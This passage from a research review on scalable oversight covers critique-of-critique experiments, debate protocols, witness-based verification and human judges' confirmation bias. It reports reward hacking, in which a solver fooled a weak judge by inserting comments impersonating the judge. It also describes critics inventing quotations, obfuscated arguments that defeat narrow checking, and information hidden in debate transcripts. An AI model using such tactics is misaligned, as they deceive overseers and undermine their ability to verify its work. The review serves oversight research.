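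Methods that try to correct for correlation between judges have done poorly so far. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the judges' votes, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when they used correct answers to set the weights. Hossain and colleagues designed one filter that discounts agreement between judges who tend to err together and another that discounts support from a group of judges with a known bias. Neither did better overall than a plain majority vote across eight factuality datasets.

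Correlation between judges' votes can also mislead. In one experiment, researchers changed the answer key so that a biased group of judges led the majority astray more often. The votes became less correlated, so the panel appeared more independent, but its decisions became less reliable. Their methods for choosing between voting rules need about 100 trusted labels, which nobody can supply for work beyond every available expert.

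Bowkis and colleagues consider existing oversight methods inadequate for fuzzy judgements because none combines correlated probabilities satisfactorily. They suggest borrowing Bayesian networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, from safety engineering. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its success would determine the studies' score. People would have less to read and combine, but the new studies would score well for faithfully reproducing a false assumption made throughout the original research.

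These proposals are still research ideas. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. DeepSeek's use of meta-verification to train its proof-writing model is arguably an exception, but that system works on competition mathematics, where the tasks are clearly defined.

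## Is a critique easier to judge than an answer?

The sceptics' argument is mainly about fuzzy judgements, which are hard to experiment on because they have no answer key. Researchers can still measure whether critiques of critiques help on tasks that do have one, such as exam questions. Wen and colleagues did this in three experiments, which compare answering a question alone, judging two responses (C¹), judging two critiques (C²) and judging two critiques of critiques (C³).

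### People judging people

The researchers recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. Each of the five tasks had 64 multiple-choice questions. The English questions came from CET-6, a test for Chinese university students that few participants had passed. Mathematics and Chinese reading came from high-school material for the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, and two sets of reasoning questions came from the civil service exam. The researchers assigned work at random so that everyone took part at several levels. Participants could not look anything up.

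| Task | Answering alone | C¹ | C² | C³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6% | 78.6% | 84.4% | – |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | – |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | – |

Accuracy rose at every level in every task. Moving from answering to judging responses added 11 points on average, and moving from there to C² added just under 5.

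People generally worked faster at higher levels, although they had more to read. On Gaokao Chinese, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes for an answer to 13.9 for a critique and 10.3 for a C². Mathematics was the exception, with times of 14.6, 14.6 and 15.5 minutes for the same levels and 14.1 for a C³. Confidence, which people rated from 1 to 5, never fell from one level to the next. Between answering alone and C³, it rose from 3.2 to 4.0 in mathematics and from 3.1 to 3.8 in English. Higher levels felt easier, but people may also feel more confident just because they have seen others agree.

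### Spending the same effort on voting

A C² judge builds on four earlier pieces of work, so some improvement is expected. An equal-effort comparison sets one C² against a majority vote of five responses or three critiques.

| Task | Vote of five responses | Vote of three critiques | One C² | C² minus the better vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% | 0.2 points |
| Gaokao mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% | 4.0 points |
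| Gaokao Chinese | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 0 points |
| Figure puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% | 1.6 points |
| Civil service reasoning | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% | 1.0 point |

With 64 questions, one question is worth 1.56 points. The advantage in mathematics is therefore less than three questions, and in the other tasks it is one question at most. These differences are small compared with the noise. If *p* is the accuracy, the standard error of a score on 64 questions is:

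√(p(1 − p)/64)

This comes to 3.6 points for the mathematics score and 6.1 for the English one. The uncertainty about the difference between two methods may be smaller, because both were tested on the same questions, but the paper gives no confidence intervals. Pooling the five tasks helps only a little, because the average advantage is 1.4 points, or about four questions out of 320, and the standard error of a score on 320 questions is still about 2 points.

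Some evidence favours C². It never did worse than either vote, and it beat the vote of critiques in four tasks and tied in one. If the two methods were equally good, C² would win all four untied comparisons one time in 16. Comparing C² with the better of the two votes for each task, chosen after seeing the results, is also slightly unfair to C². So the experiment is compatible with both a modest benefit from C² and no benefit.

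The evidence for the first level is stronger. Averaged across the five tasks, a single critique of two responses was about as accurate as a vote of five responses (75.7% compared with 75.8%), and it took three units of effort instead of five.

The equal-effort results for C³ are similar to those for C². On CET-6, one C³ scored 67.2%, while the best vote requiring equal effort scored 63.3%. In mathematics, the scores were 93.8% and 91.1%. Each lead amounts to between one and three questions.

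Wen and colleagues also stress that C² beat naive voting, which pools the answers from all lower levels, by 3 to 9 points. But naive voting is a weak baseline, since a single critique also beat it in all five tasks.

### People judging models

The second experiment is closer to real oversight because the people were weaker than the models they judged. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, in two sizes (7 billion and 72 billion parameters), wrote the responses and the lower-level critiques, and a person made only the final judgement. The questions were difficult high-school mathematics problems and questions from TEM4, an exam for English majors. The researchers left out any that a model always or never got right.

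Working alone, people scored 43.8% in mathematics and 34.4% in English. The smaller model scored 46.1% and 52.3%, and the larger one 63.3% and 65.6%. The table below gives people's accuracy when judging the models' work. The figures in brackets are the differences, in percentage points, from the accuracy of that work.

| Test and model | C¹ | C² | C³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% (+7.0) | 56.3% (+8.6) | 54.7% (+3.9) |
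| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% (+5.5) | 70.3% (+8.6) | 65.6% (+1.6) |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% (+7.0) | 67.2% (+5.5) | 64.1% (−0.8) |
| English, larger model | 67.2% (+1.6) | 64.1% (−1.6) | 71.9% (+3.9) |

People were more accurate than the work they were judging in ten of the twelve cases. This is encouraging, since a person who could answer only a third of the English questions might have made things worse. People also did better than the model at the same level in six of eight cases, so they were adding something the model's own critiques lacked.

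However, this experiment has no voting baseline. Each person saw two pieces of the model's work and could add their own knowledge, whereas the bracketed figures compare each person's result with a single piece. A vote among several of the model's answers might have done as well without human help.

The results also give little support to the idea that judging keeps getting easier. C³ was less accurate than C² in three of the four settings, and in the fourth C² was less accurate than C¹. Averaged over the four settings, accuracy was 62.1% at C¹, 64.5% at C² and 64.1% at C³. If each setting had 64 questions, as the scores suggest, the three falls at C³ were one, two and three questions. These falls are too small to show that a third level is harmful, but the results don't show steady improvement either.

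Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People answering the English questions on their own got 34.4% right and rated their confidence at 3.2. On the easier CET-6 questions, they got 49.1% right and rated their confidence at 3.1. When they judged the smaller model's English work, their accuracy fell from C² to C³ while their confidence rose very slightly.

### Models judging models

In the third experiment, models carried out every step, using five datasets that covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, reading and common misconceptions. Across all the questions, critiques at every level generally did no better than the first responses.

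Wen and colleagues then report results for Google's Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B on harder questions, which a model had answered correctly some of the time but less than 70% of the time. C¹ was more accurate than the responses in all ten combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.8 and 15.2 points. Some of this gain may come from how the questions were selected. If a model's sampled responses to a question were often wrong, that may be partly bad luck, so a fresh attempt tends to look better. C² was more accurate than C¹ in only three of the ten combinations, by less than a point each time, and less accurate in the other seven, by up to 5.3 points.

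A breakdown of the critics' accuracy helps to explain why.

| Responses the critic received | Gemma2 9B critic right | Qwen2.5 14B critic right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Guessing between one right and one wrong response would give 50%, so neither critic had much ability to tell them apart. Gemma also overturned more than a third of the pairs in which both responses were right. Qwen almost always agreed with two right responses, but it was almost never right when both were wrong. When both critiques it received were wrong, Qwen's C² was right 1.6% of the time, and Gemma's 4.8%.

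Take again two independent responses that are each right 60% of the time, for which a judge who always picks the better one scores 84%. With Qwen's measured rates, the critic's accuracy would be:

0.36 × 0.984 + 0.48 × 0.555 + 0.16 × 0.011 ≈ 62%

Nearly all of the possible gain is lost on the mixed pairs. Judging further critiques can't recover much of it unless the judge is better at telling right from wrong than the critic was.

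These are small models from 2024, and current ones would do much better on the same questions. But the breakdown is useful for any critic, and Wen and colleagues don't provide it for people, so we don't know how often their human judges found the right answer when both pieces of work they saw were wrong. In the 40-step proof, the equivalent is two critics both missing step 23.

### Limits of the three experiments

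All the questions were multiple-choice. When two critiques favour different options, the judge can often focus on those two, and even a confused judge can eliminate options or guess. Someone checking a proof has no list of possible errors to choose from.

The experiments did not test deliberate deception. The human critics were told to be fair, and the models were prompted to identify the correct answer. A model trained to win approval might defend a wrong answer, and a judge would then need to spot a false critique written to look sound.

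Each level also involved rereading everything below it, so the improvement may come from another attempt at the question with better notes. A more direct test would compare how well people judge whether a critique is correct, without having to answer the question, with how well they judge whether an answer is correct. Nie and colleagues made roughly this comparison with a model, which was much better at judging single alleged errors than whole solutions.

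### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also had the judge assess a particular answer. A strong model solves a problem and argues for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Each can then respond to the other's arguments, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called *consultancy*, the judge hears only from the solver.

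The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The researchers used test programs or hidden solutions to determine which answers were correct. They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge labels correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything doesn't get a high score.

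The table gives the gain from adding a critic. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
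| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The size of the gain depends partly on the judge's prompt, and a simpler one reduced the first figure from 14.0 to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before.

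Checking a solution was easier than producing one in all five pairings. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own and scored 76% to 91% when judging whether a given solution was correct. But the critic helped in only three pairings, so this gap is not enough to make a critique useful.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that did distinguish the successful critic-judge pairings from the failed ones. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two failed pairings, the critic was either slightly worse than the judge or less than one point better, so it had little or nothing to add. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims. Once the gpt-oss judge had a critic's opinion, it mostly summarised that opinion instead of working through the problem.

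In each of the five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so these data can't show which one matters more. In the successful pairings, judges who saw a critique scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so they were about as accurate as someone who simply adopted the critic's opinion. Matching the critic's accuracy is still valuable if the judge is trusted and the critic isn't, but the critics here were free to agree with a good solution and had no incentive to deceive.

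The rebuttals are the part of this experiment most like a C², because the solver responds to the critic's objections. They made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the full exchange. On the programming tasks, adding a second solver that argued for its own solution didn't close the gap, so extra argument alone did not explain the critic's effect. The simplest useful arrangement was an answer, one independent critique and a judge.

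### When the critic has a reason to mislead

Rebuttals might matter more if critics are rewarded for winning. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on mathematics problems, and its only reward came from the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, the solution and a critique in another, and the solution, a critique and the solver's rebuttal in a third. The critic's reward was higher when the judge rejected the solution.

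Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

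In early tests with this judge, adding a rebuttal to the critique brought no further benefit. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge worked best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither. With both, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critique alone.

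The rebuttal had more to correct when the judge was weakened, because critics facing that judge often bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Telling critics to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because the reward had trained them to object anyway. The rebuttals were not good examples of argument, since they used capital letters and made accusations against the critic, but they seemed to direct the judge back to the mathematics.

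Even with the stronger judge, critics won almost every time until the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. A critic who must be brief may not be able to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues also scored solutions only on their final answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge could identify a bad step in a proof.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports similar evidence about weak judges. In its method, two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. This result comes from one pair of models, and another pair showed no clear effect of the judge's ability.

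Results from model judges may not be a good guide to how human judges perform. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a three-turn debate raised people's accuracy on claims about unfamiliar technology from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. The study compares judgements before and after a whole debate, so it can't show whether people needed the later turns.

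### When a second level adds something

Asking a model to recheck its own verdict seems to do little. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), six models reviewed their own earlier verdicts, and accuracy fell for nearly all combinations of model and prompt. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, whose score fell only slightly. A survey, *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about stacking model judges, because they tend to share biases. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect diminishing returns from further rounds. As the material the models read becomes more similar, so do their answers, which makes a vote among them less useful.

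Second checks do better when they examine one specific claim. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes a system for finding the first mistake an AI agent makes while operating a phone. One model flags possible mistakes from screenshots, and another checks each one against what happened on the screen. The second check raised the share of reported mistakes that were real from 87.2% to 90.8%, while the system found about as many real ones as before. In 1,000 reports, this would remove about 40 of the 128 false ones. But the system found only 38% to 70% of all mistakes, depending on the agent.

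Nie and colleagues provide the best evidence from a comparison in which both methods could read and write the same amount of text. Their system, OSVerify, also separates proposing errors from checking them. They compared it with voting on whole solutions to research-level mathematics problems. With false rejections limited to 5%, OSVerify rejected more invalid solutions at every text limit they tried. Some of that advantage comes from searching the solution in pieces, so the second check can't account for all of it.

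Another of their tests comes closer to isolating it. They took an existing verifier that already examined proofs block by block and added a separate check of each error it reported. With the same limit on false rejections, this rejected 94.4% of invalid solutions to competition-level problems, compared with 89.6% for voting. The gain over an already good method is modest, but it would roughly halve the number of invalid solutions accepted.

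A second level is therefore most useful when the first produces many specific claims, some of them false, and the next checker can test those claims better than the judge could alone. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires a critique to include a witness that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. If one critic reports the division in step 23 of the proof and another invents a fault in step 12, a C² can uphold the first report and dismiss the second. If both critics miss the error in step 23, the C² judge has to find it unaided.

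## Does a serious error leave something small to check?

A critic can report the bad division in step 23 because the error has a witness, meaning a small piece of evidence that the judge can check. Here, the witness is that the step fails when x = 2. Every method that gives the judge a narrow question needs a witness of some kind, so these methods fail when a wrong answer has none or when no critic can find it.

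*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* calls a type of task *witness-admitting* if wrong answers have witnesses that someone can verify by reading only a short excerpt of the answer. The witness might be a counterexample to an intermediate result, a test that a program fails, or two lines that contradict each other. Matters of taste don't fit this definition, and neither do some claims that something exists when the argument gives no example of it.

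A verifier, which can be a person or a model, examines the witness within a fixed limit on effort and returns one of three verdicts: *upheld*, *rejected* or *unresolved*. An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic in a given group produces an objection that the verifier upholds. Critique resilience replaces an answer key, and an answer can lose this status when a better critic examines it. The scheme requires that the verifier never uphold a false witness. That is a strong assumption, since people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment accepted some plausible but false claims from a chat model.

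### Grading without an answer key

The paper tests this scheme on mathematics. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas. The other seven models then attempted each of the 352 questions, which gave 2,464 attempts. A question counted only if it and its author's answer survived criticism from the other models, which left 1,897 attempts.

The model that wrote a question also accepted or criticised each answer to it. The critic and the answerer could argue for up to five turns each, and then the six remaining models judged the criticism. People decided a case only when these judges were not unanimous. The critics disputed 618 answers, and 44 of those disputes went to a person. People also settled 17 disputes about the questions and their authors' own answers.

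Narrow questions can still take a long time to answer, even for qualified people with help. The human adjudicators had master's degrees or PhDs in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. The work took about 90 hours, which is about half an hour per claim even if that total includes 125 further claims from preliminary trials.

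When the researchers replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, the models' decisions agreed closely with the people's, and the ranking of the models hardly changed (rank correlations were between 0.98 and 1). The ranking is a weak test because few of the results depended on the final adjudicator. The agreement on individual claims is more interesting, but the people could also consult models, so some of it may be agreement between models.

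A further check used GPT-5.4, a stronger model, as the reference for what was correct. Measured this way, GPT-3.5 answered only 16% of questions correctly, but 95% of its critiques were right. The F1 scores published with these rates imply that nearly all the agreement was on one kind of verdict, probably that an answer was wrong. If so, the 95% means that the errors GPT-3.5 reported were usually real, but it doesn't show how many errors GPT-3.5 missed. That makes the gap between the two rates weaker evidence that judging is easier than answering.

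### What silence is worth

An upheld witness shows that the answer is wrong, provided the verifier is right. If no critic finds a witness, the answer may still be wrong. Suppose 50 of 100 proofs are flawed, and critics find a witness in 80% of the flawed ones. The 50 sound proofs and 10 flawed ones survive, so one survivor in six is flawed. Calculating this share requires knowing how often critics miss a flaw, and measuring that requires proofs whose flaws are already known.

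Contradictions between surviving answers give a partial estimate. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question and judged that in 160 pairs (4.2%) the two answers could not both be right. The rate was 15% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% among the four strongest models. The low rate among the strongest models is encouraging, but this comparison misses mistakes that both answers share, and strong models often share mistakes.

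Some wrong answers also pass because the critic objected to the wrong thing. Under the experiment's rules, if a critic calls a proof circular when its real fault is a missing case, the judges correctly reject the critique, but the flawed proof passes.

### Do models find the right flaw?

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) assembled long solutions for *FindTheFlaws* in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. The solutions cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers asked models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. Another model then compared the reported flaw with the experts' description.

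The table gives the best model's score on each task. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the model recognised with the share of its "correct" verdicts that were right.

| Material | Verdict (F1) | Flaw correctly named | Comparison for naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79%, a model shown the correct solution |
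| University-level theorems | 0.87 | 87% | 91%, a model shown the correct solution |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 77% | 60%, human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | – | 40% | 26%, human experts |

The last row is the closest to a C². The model is given an argument that correctly concludes that a program works or fails, and has to find the flaw in the reasoning. The best model did this in 40% of cases, compared with 77% for arguments that reached the wrong verdict. A wrong conclusion is a clue that something in the argument must fail, and subtle errors are easy to miss without it. Human experts did even worse at matching the reference descriptions, so part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about the main flaw.

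The science row is similarly ambiguous. When OpenAI's o3 was given the correct and flawed solutions side by side, it identified the same first error as the person who wrote the flawed solution only 79% of the time. A model that reports a different step may therefore have found a real problem.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But experts had to locate each flaw before it could enter the collection, and better models won't remove that limitation. Recchia and colleagues can therefore measure how often models find flaws that experts can point to, but not how many serious errors lack such a flaw.

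### Obfuscated arguments

The best-known counterexample to narrow checking comes from *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), which reported on debates between people about physics questions, such as how a melting iceberg affects the water level. Barnes and Christiano fixed several weaknesses in the debate rules but could not fix what they called the *obfuscated argument* problem. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, although neither side could say where.

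Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But reliably identifying a false claim each time the dishonest debater divides the range further would amount to factoring the number. RSA-2048 has the same kind of witness as 8,633, whose witness was 89 × 97, but the honest debater cannot produce it.

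Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find factors means little. The physics arguments worried them more, because they looked like honest ones. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports the answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. Repeating this many times gives a wrong answer plenty of plausible but false support, and the debater never has to know which subclaims are false.

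The same thing could happen to the 40-step proof. Suppose the theorem is false, and both Alice and Bob know this from a general theory that the graduate cannot follow. At least one step must fail, but neither model can tell which. If exactly one does, Bob can honestly say only that each step has a 1 in 40 chance of being the bad one. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound proof. A step that the graduate checks at random will always hold in the sound proof, and will hold 39 times out of 40 in the flawed one.

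The graduate could check all 40 steps. But suppose each step is too hard to judge and has to be split into 40 smaller ones, and each of those has to be split into 40 again. That makes 64,000 small steps, perhaps one of them false. At a minute each, checking them would take over 1,000 hours. If the graduate also wrongly faults 1% of sound steps, the objection to the real error would be one among about 640.

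Writing out the entire argument in advance doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be short, but too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Similarly, an expert may know an answer through concepts built up over years, but be unable to write an argument short enough for a layperson to check.

Honest arguments were also hard to judge. Barnes and Christiano laid out two for comparison, and fewer than half the branches of each already came to about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when it contains many flaws. They give no figures for how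 often judges were fooled, so we don't know how common the problem is in practice.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* offers a reply: the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw, only to be suitably unsure about where it is. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
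2. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely the parts are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They split that part in the same way, and continue until a part is small enough for a person to judge.

At the last level, Alice's reward is:

reward = a × (z − p)

Here p is Bob's estimate, and z is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The value of a is 1 if Alice said the estimate was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she accepted it. Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's. At earlier levels, Bob loses if Alice correctly predicts how his estimate for a claim differs from what his estimates for its parts imply. Alice also earns an opening reward when her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. The reward scale rises at each level, so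 an honest Alice who eventually exposes a false estimate gains more than she lost earlier.

Take the proof in which one unknown step is false. Bob gives each step a probability of 0.975. Alice can't find the bad step either, so she picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low. She gains 0.025 in 39 cases out of 40 and loses 0.975 in the other:

0.975 × 0.025 − 0.025 × 0.975 = 0

On average, Alice gains nothing from hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself, so Bob has defended against the false proof even though he does not know where it fails.

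The difficulty appears when the proof is sound and Bob is dishonest. He can give the same estimates, and Alice then earns only 0.025 for pointing out that one of them is too low. Bob's claim that the whole proof fails is completely wrong, but spread over 40 steps it becomes an error of 2.5 percentage points in each. The protocol therefore requires a *stable* argument, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some small ρ. For a proof that needs all 40 steps, ρ is 40, because a 2.5% chance of error in each step can add up to certain failure.

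The protocol guarantees two things. First, an honest Alice who knows the answer to every part and has a stable argument can earn at least a fixed positive reward against any Bob. Second, for every strategy that usually gives wrong answers, there is a Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's who keeps her average reward close to zero. Only the first guarantee requires stability. Alice may lose with a correct but unstable argument, so the protocol accepts more false rejections to prevent false acceptances.

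This is an advance on debates that assume unlimited computing power, but the result shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it on questions whose answers are unknown, and training would have to produce such a Bob another way. The computation he needs also grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split, and for 40 parts that factor is about 10³⁶. Halving the proof six times avoids such a large factor, but each halving has a ρ of 2 and these multiply to 64, so the proof is no more stable than before.

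The theory's first version, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem that came from how the paper defined stability. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error but still lists training experiments with language models as future work. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published their simpler protocol, which lets Bob object to over-sensitive arguments. Under their rules, Bob has one honest strategy that works whatever Alice does, whereas in prover-estimator debate his best strategy depends on hers. But the new protocol covers the same class of stable arguments, so it still excludes long proofs. One option the July revision suggests is to require proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and to use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

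### Errors that are not in any excerpt

An obfuscated argument still contains a false step, but other answers are seriously wrong even though every sentence in them is true. A summary of a drug trial might describe the results accurately but omit that a third of the patients dropped out. No excerpt of the summary reveals the omission. The critic has to bring in a passage from the trial report, and the judge has to decide whether the omission changes what a reader would conclude. Missing evidence also explained most of the false claims that Ought's judges accepted.

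A C², here a reply to the critic, can supply the witness that a critique lacks. For example, "The proof never considers negative x" is hard to confirm, because the judge would have to look through all 40 steps. But if the claim is false, the answerer can refute it by pointing to the line that covers negative x. If the answerer has every reason to find such a line and can't, the critique is probably right.

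*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* handles missing steps with a separate type of objection, called *obscurity*. A critic can object that an answer asserts a major claim without justification or uses an undefined symbol. The objection stands even if the answerer supplies the justification during the argument. This gives models a reason to write answers that people can check, but an upheld obscurity objection shows only that the answer was incomplete, and its conclusion may still be correct.

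Misplaced emphasis is harder to handle. Barnes and Christiano found that debaters could make a series of correct claims whose overall implication was misleading. The honest debater had to challenge one of the claims, but none was false. They therefore added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything both sides have said. This lets the honest debater explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion. But the judge has to weigh all the claims in that round together, the kind of fuzzy judgement narrow checking was meant to avoid.

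Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that emphasis can matter even when the verdict is right. In the debate they analyse, a model reports a long series of probabilities, and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies in each. The model can shift its reports slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Also checking for persistent bias across several rounds reduces this freedom but gives the judge more work. Holland and colleagues did not test whether information hidden in a transcript this way would sway a human reader.

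The question itself can also be at fault. If an exam asks for "the" number whose square is 4, an answer of 2 contains no error, but −2 is equally good. The evidence that a question is ill-posed can be as short as two readings that lead to different answers. But deciding whether both readings are reasonable can take expert knowledge, and experts may disagree. Reviewers of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam often disagreed about which ones were defective. The experiment with eight models adds little evidence, because only one claim that a question was ill-posed reached a human adjudicator.

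## Do people judge small questions well with a model's help?

A witness is useful only if the person who examines it reaches the right verdict. For the 40-step proof, the graduate has to accept that x may equal 2 at step 23, even if a model has just explained fluently why it can't. In the experiments on stacked critiques, people usually improved on the work they judged, but unlike annotators who review a model's draft, they did not know which answer a generally reliable model favoured.

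### When people have already seen the model's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people in that position, telling them that the model was right most of the time but not always. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. Participants answered each question on their own, then again after questioning an OpenAI chat model for as long as they liked. The model's direct answers were right for three of each person's four questions.

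With the model's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. On the 192 occasions when that answer was wrong, people chose the right one 72 times (38%), which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model's replies had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them.

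People showed some discernment, since the odds they gave to the model's answer rose on average about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Half of the participants had also read two arguments from the model, one for each answer, before the conversation. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the other participants (73% against 69%), but they did better when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

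The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of narrower questions that the model suggested they look up. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. Ten other people worked without AI help and averaged 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

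On average, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong and the research should have exposed the mistake. Offering some participants a $15 bonus per correct answer did not prevent this.

One of the questions shows how careful checking can mislead. It asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing in a single word, better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The questions the model suggested looking up included whether the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". Both sentences open the same way, so confirming this gives no reason to prefer either, but a reader could easily count it in favour of the model's answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

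Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because everyone in the main experiment saw the model's answer before starting their research. Comparing them with a large group that did the research first would show how much the order matters.

They also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' study, in which people with a chat model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged several messages with the model were right less often than those who exchanged one or none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations. But people may also have gained mainly by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy stops working once the model can correctly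 answer every question its checker can.

### Evidence without a verdict

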